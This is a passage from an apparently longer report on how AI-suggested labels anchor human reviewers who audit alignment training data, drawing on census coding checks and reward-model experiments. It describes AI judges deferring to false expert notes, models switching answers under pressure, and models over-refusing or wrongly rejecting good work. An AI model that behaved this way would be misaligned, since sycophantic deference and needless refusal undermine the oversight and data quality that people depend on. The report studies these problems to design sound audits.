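People who didn't object to a swapped answer were not always persuaded by it. In 21% of cases, people defended the swapped answer with details that appeared only in that answer. In another 34.5%, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they still remembered something about it. The rest of the unnoticed cases contained only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it". The second page also showed one answer without the other, which made a swap harder to spot than on a typical annotation platform.

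This suggests that a written reason is weak evidence of independent judgement, although it did not test anchoring, because nobody saw an AI's recommendation before choosing. Some projects ask reviewers to justify the labels they approve, hoping this will make them think. But a reviewer could write a sensible justification for a label that the AI had filled in, and an automatic check like the one in *PrivacyAlign* would find that the reason matched the label.

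Wu also tested whether AI judges would be more reliable than people. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models were much worse at resisting pressure. When Wu correctly described their choice but said the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time.

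### Suggestions can change a reviewer's standards

When people defend a choice they didn't make, it can affect their later choices. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people carried over swapped preferences for faces into new decisions, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If data review works similarly, a reviewer who approves a bad suggestion may judge the next item differently, even if that item has no suggestion attached. Wu did not follow annotators over time, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

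Reviewers without a firm initial view may be especially easy to influence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Annotators may also read the same instruction differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. In an analysis of existing datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

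An AI's label is hard to overlook, so it could easily draw a reviewer's attention. Removing inconsistent reviewers would not solve this, because someone who accepts every suggestion will look very consistent as long as the model labels similar items the same way. The filter might instead remove people who are trying, with difficulty, to think for themselves.

A reviewer's standards could also drift over a long session. After approving a run of refusals, the reviewer might start reading the principle in the paracetamol example as covering any question about a dangerous dose, and would still apply that reading if they could no longer see the AI's labels.

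### Random errors and shared leanings

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people audited a model's own alignment data with and without seeing the model's labels, and researchers then trained a model on each version. The closest evidence comes from studies that deliberately corrupt labels.

Wu trained reward models on 160,800 preference pairs after swapping the better and worse answers in a random share of them. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how strongly a reward model favours one of them. The average gap halved at about 16% wrong labels in a small model and about 33% in a larger one.

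Developers commonly judge whether a reward model's training has worked by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Accuracy hardly changed when Wu swapped some of the labels. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

The standard model of preference learning, known as Bradley–Terry, helps explain the difference. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, the ideal gap between their scores is

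gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

When 90% of people prefer A to B, A scores about 2.2 higher. Swapping 19% of the labels at random makes it look as though only 75% prefer A, which halves the gap to 1.1. But A still scores higher than B, so accuracy stays the same. With enough labels, random swaps can reverse a ranking only if they affect more than half of the labels.

A bias that reviewers share can reverse a ranking much more easily. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about annotators working under stress. The paper offers a hypothesis without new data, but the mathematics applies to anything that pushes reviewers in the same direction, because the reward model learns from the average of the labels, whatever conditions people made them under.

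Suppose 60% of blind reviewers want the model to answer the paracetamol question, compared with only 30% of reviewers who have seen the AI's refusal and rationale. The table compares the effects of random swaps and of mixing equal numbers of reviews from the two groups.

| Source of the labels | Labels in favour of answering | Score gap in favour of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reviews | 60% | +0.41 |
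| Blind reviews with 30% of labels swapped at random | 54% | +0.16 |
| Half blind reviews, half visible reviews | 45% | −0.20 |

In the last row, the reward model learns to favour the refusal, and collecting more labels in the same way would only make that result more certain.

### Errors on close calls do more damage

Wu also compared random corruption with corruption aimed at particular pairs. Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, where one answer was clearly better, and in a separate version swapped the 30% with the narrowest gaps. The table shows how often the small reward model, after training on the corrupted labels, preferred a different answer than it did when trained on the original labels.

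| Labels that Wu swapped | Test pairs on which the preference changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest calls | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping half of the labels at random leaves no information about which answers people preferred. Corrupting the labels for the closest calls did almost as much damage, even though it left 70% of the labels untouched.

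Many of the errors an anchored audit misses would probably be on close calls, since a reviewer who is sure of the answer has less reason to follow the AI. *CourtGuard* (2026) shows what close calls can look like in safety data. When it applied a different safety rubric to items from Ji and colleagues' dataset, the labels that changed were mostly on borderline cases. In a typical case, the answer neutrally presented facts that could still help someone cause harm. The safe limit for paracetamol is this kind of information.

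Wu's result probably overstates what anchoring would do, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. An AI will be right about many close calls, and a reviewer who follows it on those will improve the data. The larger reward model also tolerated more random errors than the small one, and developers use models much larger than either. But Wu's participants agreed with the original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so any new errors would add to the many already there.

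Label swapping also did damage when Wu used the reward models to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took each reward model's top-scoring answer from samples of increasing size, using the reward model trained on the original labels as the reference. By that standard, the model trained on half-swapped labels chose no better than chance. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the samples grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

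Wu had uncorrupted test labels, but if a developer's test labels came from the same visible audit as the training labels, even the small drop in accuracy might disappear.

### How a shared mistake can hide and spread

In a modern pipeline, one human label can influence many others. Liu and colleagues' annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. The final dataset contained 26 million pairs, so there were a few hundred pairs for every human label. The gold labels affected the rest of the data in several steps:

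1. The team tested the current reward model against the gold labels to find its weak spots.
2. They retrieved unlabelled pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold items as examples.
4. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked data, helped decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep.

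An anchored gold label could interfere with the first two steps. Let p be the probability that the gold label is right, according to the reward model. The system retrieves eight similar pairs if p is 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, if p is higher.

Suppose the reward model is 90% sure that refusing the paracetamol question is right. If a blind reviewer's gold label is "answer", p is 0.1 and the system retrieves eight similar questions for relabelling. If an anchored reviewer has approved the refusal, p is 0.9 and the system retrieves only one. The method is meant to find the reward model's mistakes, but it would mostly miss those that reviewers had come to share. The approved refusal could also serve as an example when language models label other questions about medicines. Liu and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their reward models did well on outside tests,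 but those tests might not cover a mistake on such a narrow subject.

A narrow mistake can be serious even if it affects few labels. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 500 might ask about taking medicines with alcohol, and the model might have wrongly chosen to refuse all of them. Only 0.5% of the dataset would be wrong, far below the level at which Wu's reward models lost half of their signal, but every example on this subject would train the next model to refuse. A random audit of 225 items would contain about one of these examples on average, and there is almost a one-in-three chance that it would contain none. If it did contain one, the audit would detect the problem only if the reviewer rejected the refusal.

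## Which review designs keep the human check independent?

Reviewers stay most independent when they record their own answer before seeing the AI's and when the developer keeps that first answer. National statistical offices reached much the same conclusion decades ago. Their clerks turned written descriptions of jobs, industries and causes of death into numbered codes, and other clerks checked the codes. Checkers who could see the first clerk's code often missed at least half of the errors.

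### How census offices tested their checkers

*Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) defines two ways of checking the code a clerk assigns to a description. In dependent verification (an older term for visible review), the checker sees the clerk's code and decides whether it is right. In independent verification (an older term for blind review), other clerks code the same description without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote settles the result.

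Statistics Sweden more or less took dependent verification for granted until results from the US Census Bureau raised doubts about it. In 1967 the Swedish agency tested the method on forms from the 1965 Swedish census that had already been coded and checked. Three especially skilled coders each independently recoded a sample, and the researchers treated the majority's code as correct. This let the researchers count the errors the original clerks had made and the errors the checkers had left in place. The table gives the results from one sample for an easy item and a hard one.

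| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the code | 1 | 3 |
| Errors before the check | 19 of 1,147 | 80 of 548 |
| Errors left after the check | 9 | 53 |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

The checkers did worse on the item that took more judgement. The 34% may make them look worse than they were, because the skilled coders disagreed with each other on 14% of the industry cases. Lyberg acknowledges that some of the "errors" the checkers let through were codes that one of the three skilled coders would also have chosen. Still, the office's rule of thumb was that dependent checkers leave about half of the wrong codes unchanged.

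Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports similar findings from the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics, which codes causes of death. In some cases dependent checkers accepted 70% of the wrong codes they saw. They almost never changed a right code to a wrong one, so their check did little harm to the data, and a manager could easily have believed it was working.

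The harm came when an office used the check to decide whether to accept a batch. Harris describes a plan in which the checker looks at 90 records and passes the batch if he or she finds errors in no more than seven. If 14% of the codes are wrong, the batch has about a 5% chance of passing when the checker catches every error, and a 71% chance when the checker catches half. A developer who uses a similar rule for batches of self-generated alignment data could also accept bad batches this way.

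Later experiments gave similar results. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) found that people checking codes missed at least 50% of the errors. Fieldworkers updating a list of homes did better, adding 81% of the homes missing from it. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* reports that fieldworkers with an existing list tend not to add missing homes or delete wrong ones. The fieldworkers may have missed less because a house is usually in plain view, while an occupation code takes interpretation. Deciding whether a model should refuse a question seems closer to assigning an occupation code.

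These checkers were all reviewing codes and lists made by other people. People defer to those too, so hiding that a label came from an AI would not be enough to make a review independent.

Dependent verification can still be a good way to correct data. Lyberg considers two groups of clerks, one that miscodes 20% of items and one that miscodes 10%, and assumes that checkers from either group catch half of the other's errors. Offices usually had the better group check the weaker group's work, which in this example would leave 10% of the codes wrong. Having the weaker group check the better group's work would leave 5% wrong. This arrangement came up in the planning of two Swedish censuses, but according to Lyberg, managers seemed to resist it.

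By the same arithmetic, an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people should label the data first, and people should then correct its labels. But if the AI mislabels 10% of items and reviewers catch half of those errors, the audit will report an error rate of 5%.

### Blind checks and a third opinion

The 1960 US census had three clerks code the same record separately. By 1970 the US and Swedish censuses were using a cheaper version, in which a third clerk coded a record only if the first two disagreed. For AI-written data, the AI can replace one of the first two clerks, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's output can replace the other.

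The National Center for Health Statistics had studied how far such agreement could be trusted. When three coders independently chose the same code for a cause of death, it was right 98.5% of the time, compared with just under 80% when only two of the three chose it. Harris calculated that two coders could settle more than 93% of the codes without a third, and the center switched to the two-coder system in 1982. That change and smaller samples together cut the staff time spent checking three kinds of medical coding by 75%. But the smaller samples also made the check less sensitive. For causes of death, a batch with 10% of its codes wrong had almost no chance of passing under the old plan and a 30% chance under the new one.

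A blind check can also go wrong when two people make the same mistake. Lyberg repeats an example in which a diagnosis gets code 111, or 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop reading at 111 will outvote a careful one who reads on, and the office will record an error against the careful coder. US health officials tested whether poor coders generally made good ones look worse in this way and found no such effect, but Lyberg thinks it must happen now and then.

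The AI and a hurried blind reviewer could make the same mistake with the paracetamol principle. If both stop after the half about self-harm and miss the half about useful health information, both will choose "refuse", and the software will find no disagreement to send to a colleague. An audit therefore needs a third person to check a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. In one series of tests that Lyberg cites, an expert judged that 0.7% to 1.8% of agreed occupation codes were wrong.

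A colleague who settles the paracetamol disagreement can be anchored too. If they see one label marked "AI" and the other "reviewer", they may side with whichever source they trust more. It would be better for them to answer first and then see both labels without the sources.

Administrative rules can also weaken a blind check. Nextgov's *Census dinged by IG for canvassing error rate* (2017) describes a US Census Bureau operation in which two clerks reviewed each block separately and an adjudicator settled disagreements. After 500 blocks, clerks with an error rate below 5% had only a sample of their work reviewed a second time. Government auditors found that every clerk had qualified for this reduced checking, and gave as a reason that adjudicators could forgive an error if the images the clerks worked from were "highly ambiguous". A similar allowance in an alignment audit could excuse most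 disagreements about values, since people can call almost any hard case ambiguous.

### Answering before the AI's view appears

Having a second blind reviewer for every item is expensive. A cheaper design uses one reviewer, who answers before seeing the AI's label and can then revise the answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to find lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Because the main comparison pooled the three designs,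 it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of when reviewers see the AI's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others saw them only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

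Answering first therefore seems to make people keep their own view, even when they should give it up. It can also offer little protection against anchoring. In Pesapane's small mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists followed the AI's altered ratings almost as often when they made their own reading first as when they did not.

The software needs to save the reviewer's first answer as well as the final one. Suppose a reviewer labels 400 items before seeing the AI's labels, and 320 of the answers match. The software then shows the AI's label on the other 80, and the reviewer changes 32 of them to match. If only the final labels are saved, the audit will show 88% agreement, and nobody will be able to tell which matches the reviewer reached alone. With both answers saved, the developer can use the original 80% to judge the AI and decide separately whether the 32 changes improved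 the data.

Those changes may well be improvements. The AI might have pointed out a sentence the reviewer had missed, or a part of the principle they had forgotten. A developer who wants the best labels could accept the revised answers, perhaps after a colleague has checked a sample, and still measure the AI against the first answers. It would also help to show reviewers the AI's label on some of the 320 matches, along with an argument for the opposite answer. Otherwise, as in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, reviewers can only revise towards the AI's answer.

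Reviewers who see the AI's label after answering each item learn to predict it, so their first answers become less independent as a session goes on. Withholding the AI's labels until the end of a batch would slow this down.

*WhoSaidIt*, the multilingual project on speakers' traits, goes further by giving the two steps to different people. One trained annotator per language labelled the texts before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then audited a random sample of the labels and reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule favours the person who worked without the AI's answer. Sending every disputed item back to its annotator would put pressure on them to accept the model's label.

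The model still had some influence, because experts based the annotators' guidelines on recurring patterns that GPT-4o had found in earlier labels. If GPT-4o suggested an odd reading of "adult" and the experts let it through, annotators could apply that reading without seeing any AI labels. The same problem is likely when developers have a model help write or clarify the principles for an audit. *WhoSaidIt* also had no comparison group that could see the model's labels, so it couldn't measure how much anchoring its design prevented.

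### Measuring anchoring in a live audit

A developer can measure the influence of suggestions during ordinary work by hiding them on a random share of items:

1. Have the AI label every item before the review begins, and store its labels.
2. Randomly assign each item to blind or visible review, separately for each reviewer and subject, so that both groups contain a similar mix.
3. Use the same screen for both, leaving out the AI's label and rationale in blind review, and shuffle the two kinds of item together.
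4. When the reviewers have finished, calculate how often their final labels match the AI's in each group.

The third step is there because small features of a task can change people's labels. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that annotators labelled hate speech differently when the questions were on one screen than when they were split across two. They also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. If reviewers did all the visible items in the morning and the blind ones in the afternoon, a developer could mistake this sort of drift for anchoring.

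The measure of anchoring is the match rate in visible review minus the match rate in blind review. If these rates are v and b, with n items in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√( v(1 − v)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

Suppose reviewers match the AI on 90% of 400 visible items and 80% of 400 blind ones. The gap is 10 percentage points and its standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15. The suggestions almost certainly had an effect, though its size is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 items in each group. With 400, a true gap of three points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance.

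It also helps to calculate the share of disagreement that the suggestions removed. Blind reviewers disagreed with the AI on 20% of items and reviewers who saw its suggestions on 10%, so the suggestions removed half of the disagreement. This share is easier to compare across tasks than the gap in agreement rates, which can't exceed 20 points if blind reviewers already agree with the AI on 80% of items. By the same measure, suggestions removed at least two thirds of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the groups that labelled the New York conversations.

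The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but a few reviewers may account for most of the gap. If ten reviewers share the 800 items equally, each has 40 visible and 40 blind items, and the 95% interval for one reviewer's gap is about 15 points either way. That is too wide to identify which reviewers are easily swayed, but a developer could do so by combining several months of data.

Reviewers who work on both blind and visible items learn the AI's habits from the visible ones and may carry them over to the blind ones. This would raise the match rate in blind review and make the gap between blind and visible review look too small. Comparing these reviewers with a few people who only do blind review would reveal the problem, but the two groups would need similar skills, or the comparison would measure differences between people.

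### What the gap leaves open

A gap of 10 points means that suggestions changed about ten more labels in every hundred towards the AI's view than away from it. The match rates are the same whether the AI was right or wrong about those ten, but the labels made with suggestions visible are 10 points more accurate if it was right about all ten and 10 points less accurate if it was wrong about all ten.

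To find out which is closer to the truth, the developer needs a better judgement on some of the items. The people who wrote the principle could label a random sample from each group, seeing only the items themselves so that other answers don't influence them. If reviewers agreed with these labels more often when they had seen the suggestions than when they hadn't, the suggestions were helping them apply the principle.

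An 80% match rate in blind review can also differ from the AI's accuracy, because reviewers make their own mistakes and share some of the AI's. Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers being inconsistent. When Statistics Sweden had coders repeat the same work three weeks later, they often chose different codes, especially for complex items, and Lyberg cites cases where coders disagreed with themselves more than 10% of the time. Having blind reviewers repeat a few items would show how much of their disagreement with the AI comes from this inconsistency.

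A small gap can be misleading too, because some reviewers may defer to the AI while others react against it, and the two effects could cancel out. Reviewers may also become less sure of an answer without changing it, so a project with refuse-or-answer labels might ask reviewers for a probability on some items.

### Planting wrong suggestions

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch the AI's errors is to plant known errors in their work. The developer takes items that the people responsible for the principle have already decided without seeing the AI's view, attaches a plausible wrong label and rationale to each, and mixes them in with the ordinary items. Some reviewers see the wrong suggestion, and others review the same item without it.

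The blind group is essential because it shows how often reviewers would choose the wrong label without seeing the AI's suggestion. Suppose reviewers approve the wrong label in 45% of 200 reviews where they see the suggestion, and choose that label themselves in 20% of 200 blind reviews. The suggestion then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 34. Without the blind group, the developer would attribute the full 45% to the AI's influence.

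Some known items also need correct suggestions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error and look excellent on those items alone. With both correct and incorrect suggestions, a developer can measure the overcorrection and undercorrection rates described earlier.

Statistics Sweden had a similar tool called a master set, a collection of descriptions whose correct codes it already knew. An office could use one to train coders, identify those who were ready to start work, and notice if someone's performance was getting worse. In the 1970 census, the master set was most useful for training, and coders spent two weeks on it before they started work.

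Feedback could be just as valuable to reviewers of alignment data, who otherwise rarely discover their mistakes. If the developer later explains each planted error, reviewers have a reason to keep checking. They should know in advance that some items are tests, but not which ones. The software must remove the planted labels before anyone trains a model on the data.

The choice of planted errors has a large effect on the result. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught copying errors far more often than conceptual ones, so a developer who planted obvious mistakes would get a misleadingly high score. Real errors from earlier versions of the model would be better test cases. Some tests should also use omissions, such as a critique with its most important fault removed, because warnings and training have done less to reduce errors of omission.

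If a third of the suggestions were wrong, reviewers would probably notice and become more suspicious than they are in normal work. Using fewer tests makes this less likely, but results take longer to collect. If a team reviews 1,000 items a week and 2% of them are tests, it will take ten weeks to collect 200 results.

Planted errors work best for clear cases, because the developer can't score an answer when the people who wrote the principle disagree about it. Anchoring probably has more influence on close calls. The developer can still compare blind and visible review on those, since the comparison doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

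### What blind review costs

Some teams have tried blind review and decided against it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two people check a language model's labels on short Polish texts, using 24 labels for emotions and qualities such as "trustworthy" or "ironic". On 40 texts with the model's labels visible, the two people agreed with each other and with the model between 70% and 80% of the time. When the team hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team went back to visible review for another 160 texts.

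This is some evidence that anchoring can be weak even on a subjective task, but the test was very small. The paper doesn't give the size of the drop. The margin of error for comparing 40 texts with 40 others would be about 4 points if the 24 labels on each text were independent, and about 19 points if they were perfectly correlated. The real margin is somewhere in between, so the test could easily have missed a gap of several points. The two people had also just finished a round in which they could see the model's labels, and may have remembered how the model tended to use them.

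The extra time is easier to believe, because the Czech grammar annotators and the policy experts also worked much more slowly without suggestions. Making all review of a large dataset blind could mean reviewing far fewer items.

Reviewing only a sample blind adds much less time than reviewing every item blind. If review takes 30 seconds an item with the AI's output visible and 45 seconds without it, checking 10,000 items with the output visible takes about 83 hours. Reviewing a random 1,000 of them blind instead adds a little over four hours, or 5%. Those 1,000 items provide the independent measurement, and reviewers can still use the AI's help to correct the other 9,000.

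Lyberg lists other drawbacks that would apply to AI audits. Independent checks are more disruptive, and supervisors find out later that someone's work is getting worse because they must wait for the second answer. Reviewers also don't get to see what the AI would have noticed. For long material, a developer could show relevant passages without a verdict, or arguments for both answers, although either can still steer a reviewer towards the AI's view.

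Visible review can be a reasonable choice when the goal is only to correct data. Beck describes a project to extract emissions figures from company reports, where combining a language model's labels with checks by non-experts greatly reduced the work left for specialists. Reviewers on a project like that can look up the right answer in the report. Blind review is worth more for alignment data, where the reviewers' own judgements may be the only evidence of the right answer.

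### Could a second AI do the blind review?

An AI reviewer is much cheaper than a person and in one respect easier to keep blind, because a developer can start a fresh copy of the model for every item, with no memory of earlier labels. But many systems give an AI judge notes from previous reviewers or the first model's account of its work, and recent experiments suggest that these can change its verdict.

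Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, open files and query databases to check whether another AI had completed a task. Each judge first gave its verdict without any hints. The team then asked again, adding a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct initial verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

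In one case, an AI had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the work because the expert had supposedly found a problem. The two Claude models in the experiment investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in most of their harmful changes (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about a tenth of correct verdicts.

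When Sonnet 4.6 was asked to list the errors in failed work, notes attributed to a domain expert swayed it most and notes attributed to an earlier AI judge swayed it least. Notes that made a confident claim also swayed it more than notes that asked it to check for a particular error. A developer who has people approve labels before an AI inspects them would therefore be unwise to tell the AI that an expert has approved them.

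Brown and colleagues also tried adding one line that warned the judge not to rely on earlier reviews. For Sonnet 4.6, the warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note led the judge to correct from 30% to 12%. The warning seems to have made the judge rely less on the note in general, without making it much better at telling when the note was right. Leaving the note out would remove its influence entirely, but those corrections would be lost too.

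An AI's account of its work can affect a reviewer differently from its verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had chosen them, a short account, or a long one in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement. The models caught almost all of the bad recommendations regardless of the account's length, but longer accounts led some models to reject more of the good ones. In the most affected model, the share of good recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The results for two Claude models barely changed.

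When the reviews weren't labelled, the judge complained in about 60% of these mistaken rejections that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and prevented many of the mistakes, though some models still became more suspicious as the account grew longer. The reviews on the screen always contained the evidence against a bad recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long account can hide an error that is harder to find.

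An audit that relied on such a judge could greatly overstate the error rate, even if the judge caught every error. If 90% of an AI's labels were right, a judge that rejected all the wrong ones but also 58% of the right ones would report an error rate of 62% instead of 10%. A developer could detect this by planting both right and wrong suggestions, and should test an AI reviewer this way, just as it would a person.

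These experiments mostly used tasks with a definite answer. When Brown and colleagues looked at more subjective judgements, the AI judges had less need to invent evidence for a changed verdict, because they could reinterpret the evidence they had already found. The same could happen with the paracetamol question. A judge that had decided the model should answer could read "drinks wine most evenings" as a warning sign after being shown that someone else had chosen to refuse.

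Hiding the earlier verdict would prevent this, but it would not make the second AI's mistakes independent of the first's. Shi and colleagues found more overlap between two leading models' errors than between people's errors and a model's. A second AI is more useful for choosing which items people should review. It can label every item without seeing the first AI's answers. The developer can then send blind reviewers the items on which the two AIs disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, without telling the reviewers which are which.
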